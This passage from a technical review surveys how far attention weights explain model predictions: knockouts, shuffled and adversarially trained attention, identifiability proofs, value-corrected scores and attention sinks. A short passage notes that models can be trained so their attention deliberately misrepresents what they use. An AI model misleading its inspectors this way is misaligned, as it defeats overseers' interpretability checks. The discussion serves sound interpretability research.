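Zeroing the attention weights from the last position to "Beats Music" in layers 20 to 28, unlike deleting the name from the prompt, leaves at least two other routes for information about the subject to reach the last position. The last position may have attended to the subject in an earlier layer, and the residual connections carry that information to later layers. Or the position of "owned" may have attended to the subject, and the last position can then attend to "owned".

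Geva and colleagues call this information leakage and blocked links in several layers at once to reduce it. In GPT-2, cutting the relation's links in one layer at a time made no significant difference. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, blocks links across windows of layers for the same reason. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) leaves the indirect routes open, because closing them all would mean intervening in every layer and would hide which layer matters. Its results therefore measure what the direct link adds at each depth. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) tests the routes separately in models that answer questions about audio, by cutting the links from audio to answer, from audio to prompt, and from prompt to answer.

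Information may start to spread between positions in a model's early layers. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) deleted the same quarter of the image tokens either before they entered a model or at its layer 8. In two models, each tested on two datasets, the later deletion disturbed the answer 49% to 72% less. This is consistent with other positions having already received information from the deleted tokens, although a deletion at layer 8 also leaves fewer layers to disturb.

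### A knockout with control links

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied knockout to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description of when it applies. The model scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. To see whether the model follows the name or the description, they moved every name onto another option's description. A version they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name, and hence the wrong description, in 66.9% of 320 questions.

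They then cut different links to the markers in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The table's middle column covers the 160 questions of two types that they had not used to choose which components to study. The last column gives accuracy on all 320 questions with the names in their proper places.

| Links cut | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
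| Option's own name to marker | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Option's own description to marker | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Text to marker | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| Question to marker | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Other options to marker | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The control links make this result much stronger than a single knockout would be. If the disruption came only from unusual internal states, cutting other links in the same layers should have disrupted the model too.

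With the original names, though, cutting the name links lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the name and description agree in these ordinary questions and the model can answer from either. A researcher who tried the knockout only on such questions would have concluded that the name links don't matter. The same redundancy may explain why many decisions didn't flip in Serrano and Smith's tests, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that a model ignores a weight.

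The links from the text show particularly clearly how a link differs from a token. When Khan and his co-authors cut these links in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The questions are about the text, so the information the model needs from it must reach the score through other tokens or through the two further layers that mix all the tokens after the encoder.

They also checked whether attention weights would have identified the layers where cutting the links mattered most. Across 13 overlapping windows of four layers, the average weight from markers to names had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the effect of cutting those links. But layers 5 and 6 had some of the largest weights on names, and cutting the links in the early windows had far less effect than cutting them in layers 14 to 19. For single heads, the weight on names had no correlation (0.01) with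 the effect of ablating the head, which is a different intervention because it replaces everything the head passes on. The team had wrongly predicted that the model reads the names in the first third of its layers. The evidence covers one small model and synthetic questions.

### How far to trust a knockout

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) warns that the intervention is "not ecological": the model never runs with cut links in normal use, so any change in probability might be a reaction to the cut itself. The paper offers as partial reassurance that only cuts in particular places have large effects. It also notes that knockout could miss information spread across many links that each carry a little.

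Cutting random links provides a useful baseline for cutting chosen ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) selected four links and compared them with 1,000 random sets of four. The chosen set scored 0.532 on the paper's measure of how much of an effect a cut removes. Random sets with the same kinds of links had a median score of 0.093, and the chosen set was at their 99th percentile. When the four links were cut one at a time, their scores totaled only 0.472, so scores for single links can't simply be added to get the score for a set.

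Rescaling also affects the outcome in real models. Setting a token's value vector to zero leaves the other attention weights unchanged, so it corresponds to removal without rescaling, though Geva and colleagues regard it as effectively the same kind of block as a knockout. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the start token of π0.5, a robot-control model. That token draws much attention but has a small value vector. Averaged over layers, removal with rescaling changed the attention layer's output by 5.67, and zeroing the value changed it by 2.96. But removal with rescaling had the smaller effect on the robot's planned actions, with a median deviation of 0.036 over 15 starting situations, compared with 0.238 for zeroing the value. Zheng and colleagues could not explain how the larger immediate change led to the smaller final one. The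 removal formula gives the exact change in a single average, but later layers can shrink or amplify that change.

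## Substituting different attention weights

Zeroing a weight removes one item from the average. Researchers can also keep every item and distribute the weights differently. This tests the strongest reading of a heatmap, that the highlighted words are the only explanation of the output. Jain and Wallace call the substituted weights counterfactual attention weights.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

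In their first test, they randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions, kept the hidden states fixed, and measured the total variation distance between the new output and the old one. They repeated this 100 times for each text and took the median distance. For the film review in which the BiLSTM highlights "waste", the median was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights hardly changed the prediction.

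This result depends on the values as well as the weights. In the three-token example, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 1.5 and −3, swapping the first two weights changes the top-ranked token but only raises the average from 0.75 to 0.90. Giving the largest weight to the third token lowers the average to −1.25 or −1.35, depending on the order of the other two weights. If a text has one dominant weight and shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction, most of its hidden states probably push the prediction the same way.

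In the second test, an optimiser looks for k new sets of weights, a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᵏ⁾, that are as far as possible from the original weights a. With JSD for Jensen-Shannon divergence and TVD for total variation distance, the problem is to maximise

Σ_i JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a) + (1 / (k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(y(a⁽ⁱ⁾), y(a)) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum pushes each new set away from the original and the second pushes the sets away from one another. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the output has more entries and small changes add up. In practice they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, then recorded the largest divergence among the sets that stayed within the limit.

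For the film review, the optimiser found weights that highlight "was" and still give an output of 0.01. For many texts the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69, so the new weights lay almost entirely on other words. A dominant original weight made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

Discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the prediction a lot, and the optimiser found only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes and that the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. The negative summaries have no such words, and very different weights barely changed their predictions.

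The limit of 0.01 is looser when the model is confident. At an output of 0.01, it allows anything from 0 to 0.02, so the raw score before the final squashing function can take any value below about −3.9. At an output of 0.5, the raw score can move by only 0.04. Some of the extreme alternatives may therefore change the classifier's evidence considerably while barely changing the probability.

### Why other weights give the same output

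Suppose that a text has T tokens and that each value vector has d entries. Changing the weights by c_1 to c_T leaves the average as it was if

c_1 v_1 + … + c_T v_T = 0 and c_1 + … + c_T = 0

The first condition gives d equations, one per entry, and the second gives one more, which keeps the sum of the weights at 1. If T > d + 1, the T weights can therefore change in at least T − d − 1 independent directions while meeting both conditions. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is possible.

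The three-token example has T = 3 and d = 1, so the weights can move along only one direction, (−9, 8, 1), without changing the average. Adding 0.05 times this direction to the original weights gives (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), and the average is still 0.15 + 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.75, but the second token now ranks first. The furthest the weights can move is to (0.94, 0, 0.06) one way and (0, 0.83, 0.17) the other. Either of the first two tokens can lose all its weight, but the third always keeps between 6% and 17%, because only its value, −3, is below the average. The average constrains some weights much more than others, and it may constrain the weights on words that indicate diabetes in the same way.

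Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved the general result for transformer heads in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so weights become non-identifiable once a text has more than 65 tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, the weights for each position that gathers information can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 such directions. Shorter texts can have them too if some value vectors are combinations of others. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which two tokens have identical value vectors and can exchange weight without affecting the output.

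This proof explains only part of what Jain and Wallace found. Their BiLSTM's hidden states have at least 128 entries, while the average SST sentence has 19 words, so the weighted average of the hidden states would normally determine the attention weights. But Jain and Wallace kept only the prediction fixed. A two-class prediction depends on a single raw score, so the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for the score and one for their sum, instead of d + 1. The weights can therefore change in at least 17 independent directions for a 19-word sentence and at least 177 for a 179-word film review.

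### Alternatives that queries and keys could produce

A transformer head computes its attention weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this restricts the alternative weights, which the argument so far has treated as free numbers. A head's match scores form a table with one row per query and one column per key. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 or fewer rows. Any alternative weights must also come from a table that meets this condition.

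Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights for each. Every alternative would have required a table of higher rank than the head could produce. However, they drew the alternatives at random, and random tables almost always have full rank, so a deliberate search might still find one of low enough rank. They claim only that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, and accept that the weights can still be non-unique.

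They also changed the architecture to make alternative weights rarer. With value vectors of 512 entries, the weights remained identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. This model classified IMDB reviews with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the standard version with the same key size. Whether the weights are unique therefore depends partly on how the model is designed, at least for small classifiers.

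### Projecting the weights

Another approach keeps the architecture and removes the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the weighted average. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and correlated with it less as texts got longer. Raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the token that separates sentences, but effective attention doesn't.

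Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the three-token example it is (0.06, 0.09, −0.18), which still gives an average of 0.75. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a projection that keeps the sum at 1, called efficient attention. It gives (0.42, 0.46, 0.12) for both the original weights and the alternative (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), which removes the ambiguity. But it gives the second token the most weight, although the model gave the first token twice as much weight as the second. Efficient attention is therefore a unique description of the average but doesn't show how the model computed it.

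Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention never contains negative weights, which would make it a probability distribution. Three tokens with values 1, −1 and 0 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are a counterexample, because the projection gives roughly 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

Their experiments, which use the 2019 type of classifier, are also less convincing than they suggest. They describe the efficient attention of original and adversarial weights as nearly the same, yet their appendix lists distances between the two from 0.15 on AG News to 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. Some difference is expected, because two sets of weights can produce different averages that lead to the same prediction. To show that efficient attention affects the output, they replaced each weight a with 1 − a before projecting. As described, the new weights sum to T − 1 (178 for an average film review) instead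 of 1, so the prediction may have changed only because the input to the last layer was so unusual.

### Two objections to the counterfactual tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist but raise two objections to the conclusions drawn from them in the 2019 tests. The first is that a trained component computes the attention weights, so they cannot vary freely. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking that any single set of parameters could produce them all. They had themselves noted that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

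This objection resembles the validity condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. But if the substituted weights leave the average exactly the same, the later layers receive the same vector they would have received anyway, so their output can't be caused by an unfamiliar input. The only remaining objection is then that the attention component would never have produced those weights.

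The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the adversarial examples for question answering, the new weights often fall on another occurrence of the right word. In one story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Attending to "garden" in the sentence about John also gives the right answer, though a reader would object to it as an explanation.

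They proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTM classifiers and six of the original datasets.

### Uniform weights, before and after training

In the first test, they trained each model again with uniform weights to see whether the task needs attention at all. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms. The last column comes from *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), which imposed uniform weights on BiLSTMs that had already learned to use attention.

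| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, retrained with uniform weights | Points lost by retraining | Points lost when a trained model gets uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 6.9 | All (F1 falls to 0) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

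Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the two news datasets are useless for the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and exclude them from their other tests. The last column makes that decision questionable. A network can learn to sort newsgroup posts without attention, but replacing the attention weights of a network trained with attention lowers its score by almost 10 points. The two models differ slightly (Tutek and Šnajder used a slightly larger hidden state and averaged five runs), but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Retraining without attention shows whether the task requires it, but a heatmap is supposed to describe one particular trained model, which may rely on attention even when the task doesn't require it.

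### Eight random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of the same procedure can produce different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models from eight random seeds and used the differences between the models' attention weights as a baseline for judging adversarial weights. On SST, the weights stayed similar from seed to seed, which makes very different adversarial weights look unusual. On negative diabetes summaries, changing the seed alone produced widely different weights, so the large divergences Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

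One could also read the second result as supporting Jain and Wallace. If the heatmap for a summary depends on the seed, the data and architecture didn't determine it, and a doctor who looks at only one model can't know that. Stability across models doesn't make attention faithful either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, found that attention scores agreed strongly between models, with squared correlations of 0.75 to 0.98. Ablation scores, which measure the effect of removing parts of the input, agreed much less. The smallest Qwen model attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models, even though its predictions and ablation scores were outliers.

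### Learned weights as guides for a simpler network

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word without its neighbours. They gave this network fixed attention weights during both training and testing. If the BiLSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler network. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

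| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Weights from the adversarial model were much worse on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to the dataset's mix of positive and negative cases and to a few highly predictive words that make good weights hard to replace. They note that the adversarial weights for Anemia were also closer to the ordinary ones.

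This is good evidence that learned attention isn't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the weights can help the simple network without reflecting how the BiLSTM uses its input. For example, a BiLSTM that has processed a whole review might put more weight on favourable words in reviews it classifies as favourable, and its weights would then give the simple network part of its prediction. In the diabetes comparison, the adversarial model's weights may also be less useful partly because it was a worse classifier, scoring 0.690 on the task itself compared with 0.775 for the ordinary model. On IMDB, though, the adversarial model was as accurate as the ordinary one and its weights were still of little use.

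The comparison also assumes that weights must apply to words to count as an explanation. An adversarial BiLSTM could put most of its weight on a comma whose hidden state summarises the review. Its weights would correctly identify the state it used but would be useless to a network that receives only the comma.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applied the same approach to translation. It trained student models to reproduce a larger model's translations while injecting importance scores from that model into the students' attention. Attention weights and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting value vectors to zero, helped the students most, ahead of several gradient-based methods. However, this setup favours attention weights because a student's attention component is designed to use something like them. Other kinds of scores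 may help less simply because they have a different shape.

### A model trained to attend elsewhere

The fourth test answers the objection about free weights directly. Instead of searching for new weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. For each text, its loss was

TVD(y_a, y_b) − λ KL(a_a, a_b)

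where the subscript a marks the adversarial model and b the ordinary one. A larger λ puts more emphasis on moving the attention away. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has much less freedom than the earlier optimiser.

With λ at 0, the second model learned only to copy predictions, and its attention was still close to the first model's, with an average divergence between 0.04 and 0.10. The next table gives the results for larger values of λ. For the middle columns, the researchers selected the most accurate adversary with a divergence above 0.4. The last two columns give the first setting at which the divergence reached 0.69, which is practically its maximum. For SST, they give the largest divergence reached.

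| Dataset | F1, ordinary | Divergence | F1 | Divergence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.41 | 0.775 | 0.69 | 0.645 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.48 | 0.942 | 0.69 | 0.888 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.51 | 0.823 | 0.65 | 0.811 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.41 | 0.906 | 0.69 | 0.888 |

For comparison, the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) have a divergence of only 0.12. A model can therefore learn substantially different attention with almost no loss of accuracy. On IMDB, the near-maximal adversary lost 1.4 points and still did better than the model with uniform weights. On Diabetes, it lost 13 points and did worse than the uniform model.

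Wiegreffe and Pinter say that most of their results lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that the text-by-text search exaggerates how easy it is, since it achieved larger divergences with smaller changes in the predictions than any of their trained models. Their numbers support both statements. Still, the IMDB result comes close to providing the adversarial model they had said the original argument lacked.

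Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test and doubt that it can show much. A second model that copies the first model's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data. A large difference between the two heatmaps doesn't show whether the second is a misleading explanation or another good one, such as a different set of favourable words in the same review. More fundamentally, the second model has different hidden states, so its heatmap doesn't describe the first model and can't show that the first heatmap was wrong.

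The ability to train such models does matter if someone has a reason to mislead. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) showed that a model can be trained so that its attention weights do not reflect the information it uses.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to explain why a BiLSTM tolerates substituted weights. In the 2019 classifiers, the last layer is linear up to the raw score, so the raw score for a whole text is

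s = a_1 s_1 + … + a_T s_T

where s_t is the raw score that the last layer would give if all the weight were on position t. If every s_t is about the same, any weights lead to the same prediction. They found almost exactly this. For a sentence from SST, most positions on their own gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even positions with neutral words. On AG News, single positions gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89.

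Their explanation is that classification gives the encoder no reason to keep information about individual words. It can write the verdict into every hidden state instead. They therefore added a penalty during training, tying, which Jukić and colleagues later tested with other attribution methods. For a text of T words, with h_t as the hidden state and e_t as the vector for word t, it is

(δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

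The constant δ sets its strength. The table compares ordinary and tied models before and after shuffling the attention weights. F1 scores are in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary, F1 | Ordinary, points lost by shuffling | Tied, F1 | Tied, points lost by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
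| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points and made the models depend far more on their weights. On AG News, the average probability from a single position fell from 0.89 to 0.62. Jain and Wallace reported that shuffling often changes outputs very little. That is true for many texts, but the ordinary models still lost 13 or 22 points over a whole test set, which isn't negligible.

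Keeping word information in the hidden states does not seem to be enough to change the effect of shuffling the attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder also built models that add each word's vector to its hidden state or append it. Adding the vector gave some of the highest scores on their measure of how much the states reveal about the words. But appending it barely changed the effect of shuffling on four of the five datasets, and they report comparable results for adding it. In these models, a hidden state can hold information about both its own word and the classification of the whole text. Tying may work because it leaves less room for information about the classification.

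The results come from single-layer networks. In preliminary runs with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDB model's score by only 1.4 points, presumably because more layers mix information from the words more thoroughly. It lowered the tied version's score by 21.3 points.

Tutek and Šnajder argue that a model whose predictions break when the weights change is easier to interpret, because fewer heatmaps fit each prediction. This is reasonable, but they define a faithful heatmap as one that highlights the words a human reader would consider relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tying makes a large weight on a position more likely to concern the word shown there, but shuffling weights doesn't test whether deleting that word would change the prediction.

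### What each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that a model could usually have made the same prediction with a different heatmap. Anyone who presents a heatmap as the only account of an output therefore needs further evidence, except perhaps in cases like the positive diabetes summaries. The stronger claim in their title doesn't follow from this. If a calculation got 7 by adding 3 and 4, it's correct to say so, even though 2 and 5 also add up to 7. Likewise, the model formed its average with the weights in the heatmap, even if other weights would have given the same result.

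Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights contain information about which words are useful, and that there are fewer alternatives when a single model has to produce them for every text. They didn't show, or claim to show, that the weights are faithful to the model that computed them. They conclude that the existence of adversarial weights should give pause to researchers who want one true interpretation from attention, but that people who want only a plausible account can still use it. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

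Non-uniqueness also affects studies that substitute weights to support an explanation. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads in language models with short programs that imitate their attention patterns, then measures how well the models still perform. The models did better with the programs than with the same heads removed, so the programs preserve something useful. But quite different weights can have the same effect, so the evidence would be more convincing if the programs were also compared with shuffled weights.

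## Value vectors, sign, attention sinks and mixing across layers

Most of the experiments so far judged raw attention weights. A raw weight leaves out the value vector it multiplies and the direction in which a token pushes the prediction. It can also be large just because a head puts its spare weight on the first token, and it doesn't reflect how earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. Researchers have designed corrected signals for each of these problems, but not all of these signals predict the effects of interventions better than raw weights.

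### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that it scales. In a transformer this is f(x_j), the value vector of token j after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. The score is

‖a_j f(x_j)‖ = a_j ‖f(x_j)‖

In the three-token example, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 1, 1.5 and −3, the scores are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. The tokens stay in the same order, but their scores are much closer together than their weights.

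The correction matters more in BERT, which adds a separator token after each passage of its input. On 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that many heads gave the separator large weights but short vectors. The weights and vector lengths had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than smaller weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

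As a practical check, they used the attention of a German-to-English translation model to match words in the two languages. In the best layer, the length correction lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Errors were measured against human alignments, so the result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

Interventions gave mixed results for the length correction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed words or image regions from the inputs of eight models and compared the effects with several kinds of scores. The correction raised the rank correlation between scores and effects from 0.41 to 0.48 in six simpler models, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.14 in two transformers that answer questions about images. However, removing the top-scored parts reduced the transformers' confidence slightly more with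 the correction (0.146) than without it (0.136).

### Contribution weights

Long vectors can cancel each other out, so length alone doesn't show what a token adds to the sum. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account. With o as the output and v_j as the value vector after the output matrix, a token's contribution weight is

c_j = ⟨o, a_j v_j⟩ / ‖o‖² = a_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

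The angle brackets denote the dot product, and the cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The scores sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In the three-token example they are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4. In a layer with several heads, o is their combined output, so a head that adds little to it gets small scores.

The contribution weight describes removal without rescaling, since a_j v_j is what the output loses when v_j becomes zero. If the other weights increase so that they again sum to 1, removing the third token has the largest effect in the example, although that token has the smallest contribution weight in absolute terms. The contribution weight also ignores changes perpendicular to the output. Suppose two tokens add (2, −1) and (0, 1) to give an output of (2, 0). The second token's contribution weight is 0 because its vector is perpendicular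 to the output, but removing it changes the output to (2, −1), and a later layer may depend on the second number.

Cunningham and Cirone compared four scores by removing tokens:

- the raw attention weight
- the weight times the value's length
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute contribution weight.

They ranked the tokens for each head and set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ones to zero in every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. On maths problems, ranking by contribution weights worked best for all four models at every removal rate. Removing the highest-ranked tokens did more damage than it did under the other rankings, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens did less. Results on web text were similar.

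They also removed low-ranked tokens while testing LLaMA-3.1-8B on four standard tasks: MMLU (exam questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They could remove more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked tokens by contribution weights than when they used the other scores. Raw attention did worst. Taking length into account improved the results, and taking direction into account improved them most.

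This is the best evidence that a value-corrected signal does better than raw attention on an intervention test. But the experiment set value vectors to zero, which is the intervention that contribution weights describe, so the advantage might be smaller when words are deleted or attention weights are rescaled. The experiment also ranked tokens by absolute score, so it didn't test whether tokens with negative scores work against the prediction.

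### Tokens that push against the prediction

Liu and colleagues designed a test for this, the faithfulness violation test. It has three steps.

1. Find the token with the largest score, ignoring the sign.
2. Remove it and compute the fall in confidence, ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the token), where f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.
3. Count a violation if the score and ΔC have opposite signs.

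Attention weights have no sign, so a violation occurs whenever removing the most attended token makes the model more confident. For example, removing a word of praise from a two-star review might have this effect.

The table gives the share of inputs with a violation, averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, masking it and zeroing the attention to it. The last row uses the product of attention weight and gradient from Serrano and Smith's tests. This product is negative for tokens that count against the prediction.

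| Score | Six simpler models | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × value length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the transformers, the most attended part of the input was hardly more likely than a random part to support the answer. Multiplying attention by its gradient helped a lot in the simpler models and less in the transformers.

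Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's high violation rates largely to its lack of a sign, but their own breakdown suggests a second cause. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient lowered the rate to 16%, and multiplying by only the gradient's size lowered it to 15%. On AG News, the rate was 7% with size alone and 18% with sign alone. A score without a sign can therefore avoid many violations if it picks tokens that have a large effect. The test is also rather coarse, since it looks at one token per input and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one.

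Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier simple enough to show where the sign gets lost. It has one attention layer with K heads, followed by a linear layer. With w⁽ⁱ⁾ as the part of the linear layer that reads head i, its output is

f = (1/K) Σ_i Σ_t a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ (w⁽ⁱ⁾ · v_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

The classifier predicts a positive review if f is above 0. The term in brackets can have either sign, and an average of attention weights over heads leaves the term out. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads, and the bracketed terms are 2 and −2. Its average attention is 0.5, but its contributions to f cancel out.

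Lopardo and colleagues derived exact formulas for gradients and for LIME in this model and compared them with attention. In their example review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while none of the other methods did. LIME and gradient times input were the only methods to mark a word as negative. They conclude that post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training, capture more useful information than attention weights. That follows if the user wants to know what influenced the prediction, not just how a head distributed its weight.

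### Attention sinks

A head's weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant to it. In that case, many heads in generative language models put most of their weight on the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) summarises research that treats this as "do-nothing" routing and links it to unusually large internal activations that barely depend on the context and act like a constant. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator fit the same explanation, because a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output.

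Cunningham and Cirone report that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. They give identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, which may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63% and 24%.

They also examined which factors account for differences in contribution weights. The table gives R², the share of this variation that a simple regression explains.

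| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Direction (cosine) | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, the attention weight barely predicts the contribution, while the value vector predicts much of it. For later tokens, attention is the strongest predictor, but direction is also needed. Because these regressions predict a score from its own factors, they show where an attention heatmap and a map of contributions will differ, but they don't test how the model responds to a change.

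The sink's small value vector does matter: when Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank it to zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. Zeroing the start token's value likewise affected Zheng and colleagues' robot-control model more than removing the token with rescaling.

The likely reason is the direction of the sink's value vector. The first token's value had a cosine of about −0.2 with the values of later tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. As an example, take a sink value of length 0.5 and a weighted average of the other values of length 1, with a cosine of −0.2 between them. If the sink gets all the weight, the head's output has length 0.5. The output is shortest, at 0.41, when the sink gets 76% of the weight, because the two vectors partly cancel. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the sink cancels a drift that would otherwise build up from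 many small weights on irrelevant tokens. This is still a hypothesis, which they support with the geometry of head outputs before and after removing the sink's value.

In their main comparison of scores, they protected sinks from removal. When they lifted this protection, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately, and they take this as a sign that attention wrongly ranks sinks as critical. But by their own criterion, a score is more faithful if removing its top-ranked tokens has a larger effect. The models did depend on the sinks, and the large weights correctly indicated this. Excluding sinks makes sense for finding out which words carry the relevant content, but it also removes cases in which raw attention does well.

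Sinks distort averages over heads as well. Take two heads and a text of three tokens.

| | First token | "the" | "waste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, mostly idle | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Average, then drop the first token and rescale | – | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Drop the first token and rescale each head, then average | – | 0.46 | 0.54 |

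The plain average makes the first token look most important. Dropping that token helps, but rescaling each head before averaging gives the idle head as much influence as the active one, which makes "the" look almost as important as "waste". A study that reports "average attention without the first token" should therefore state the order of these steps.

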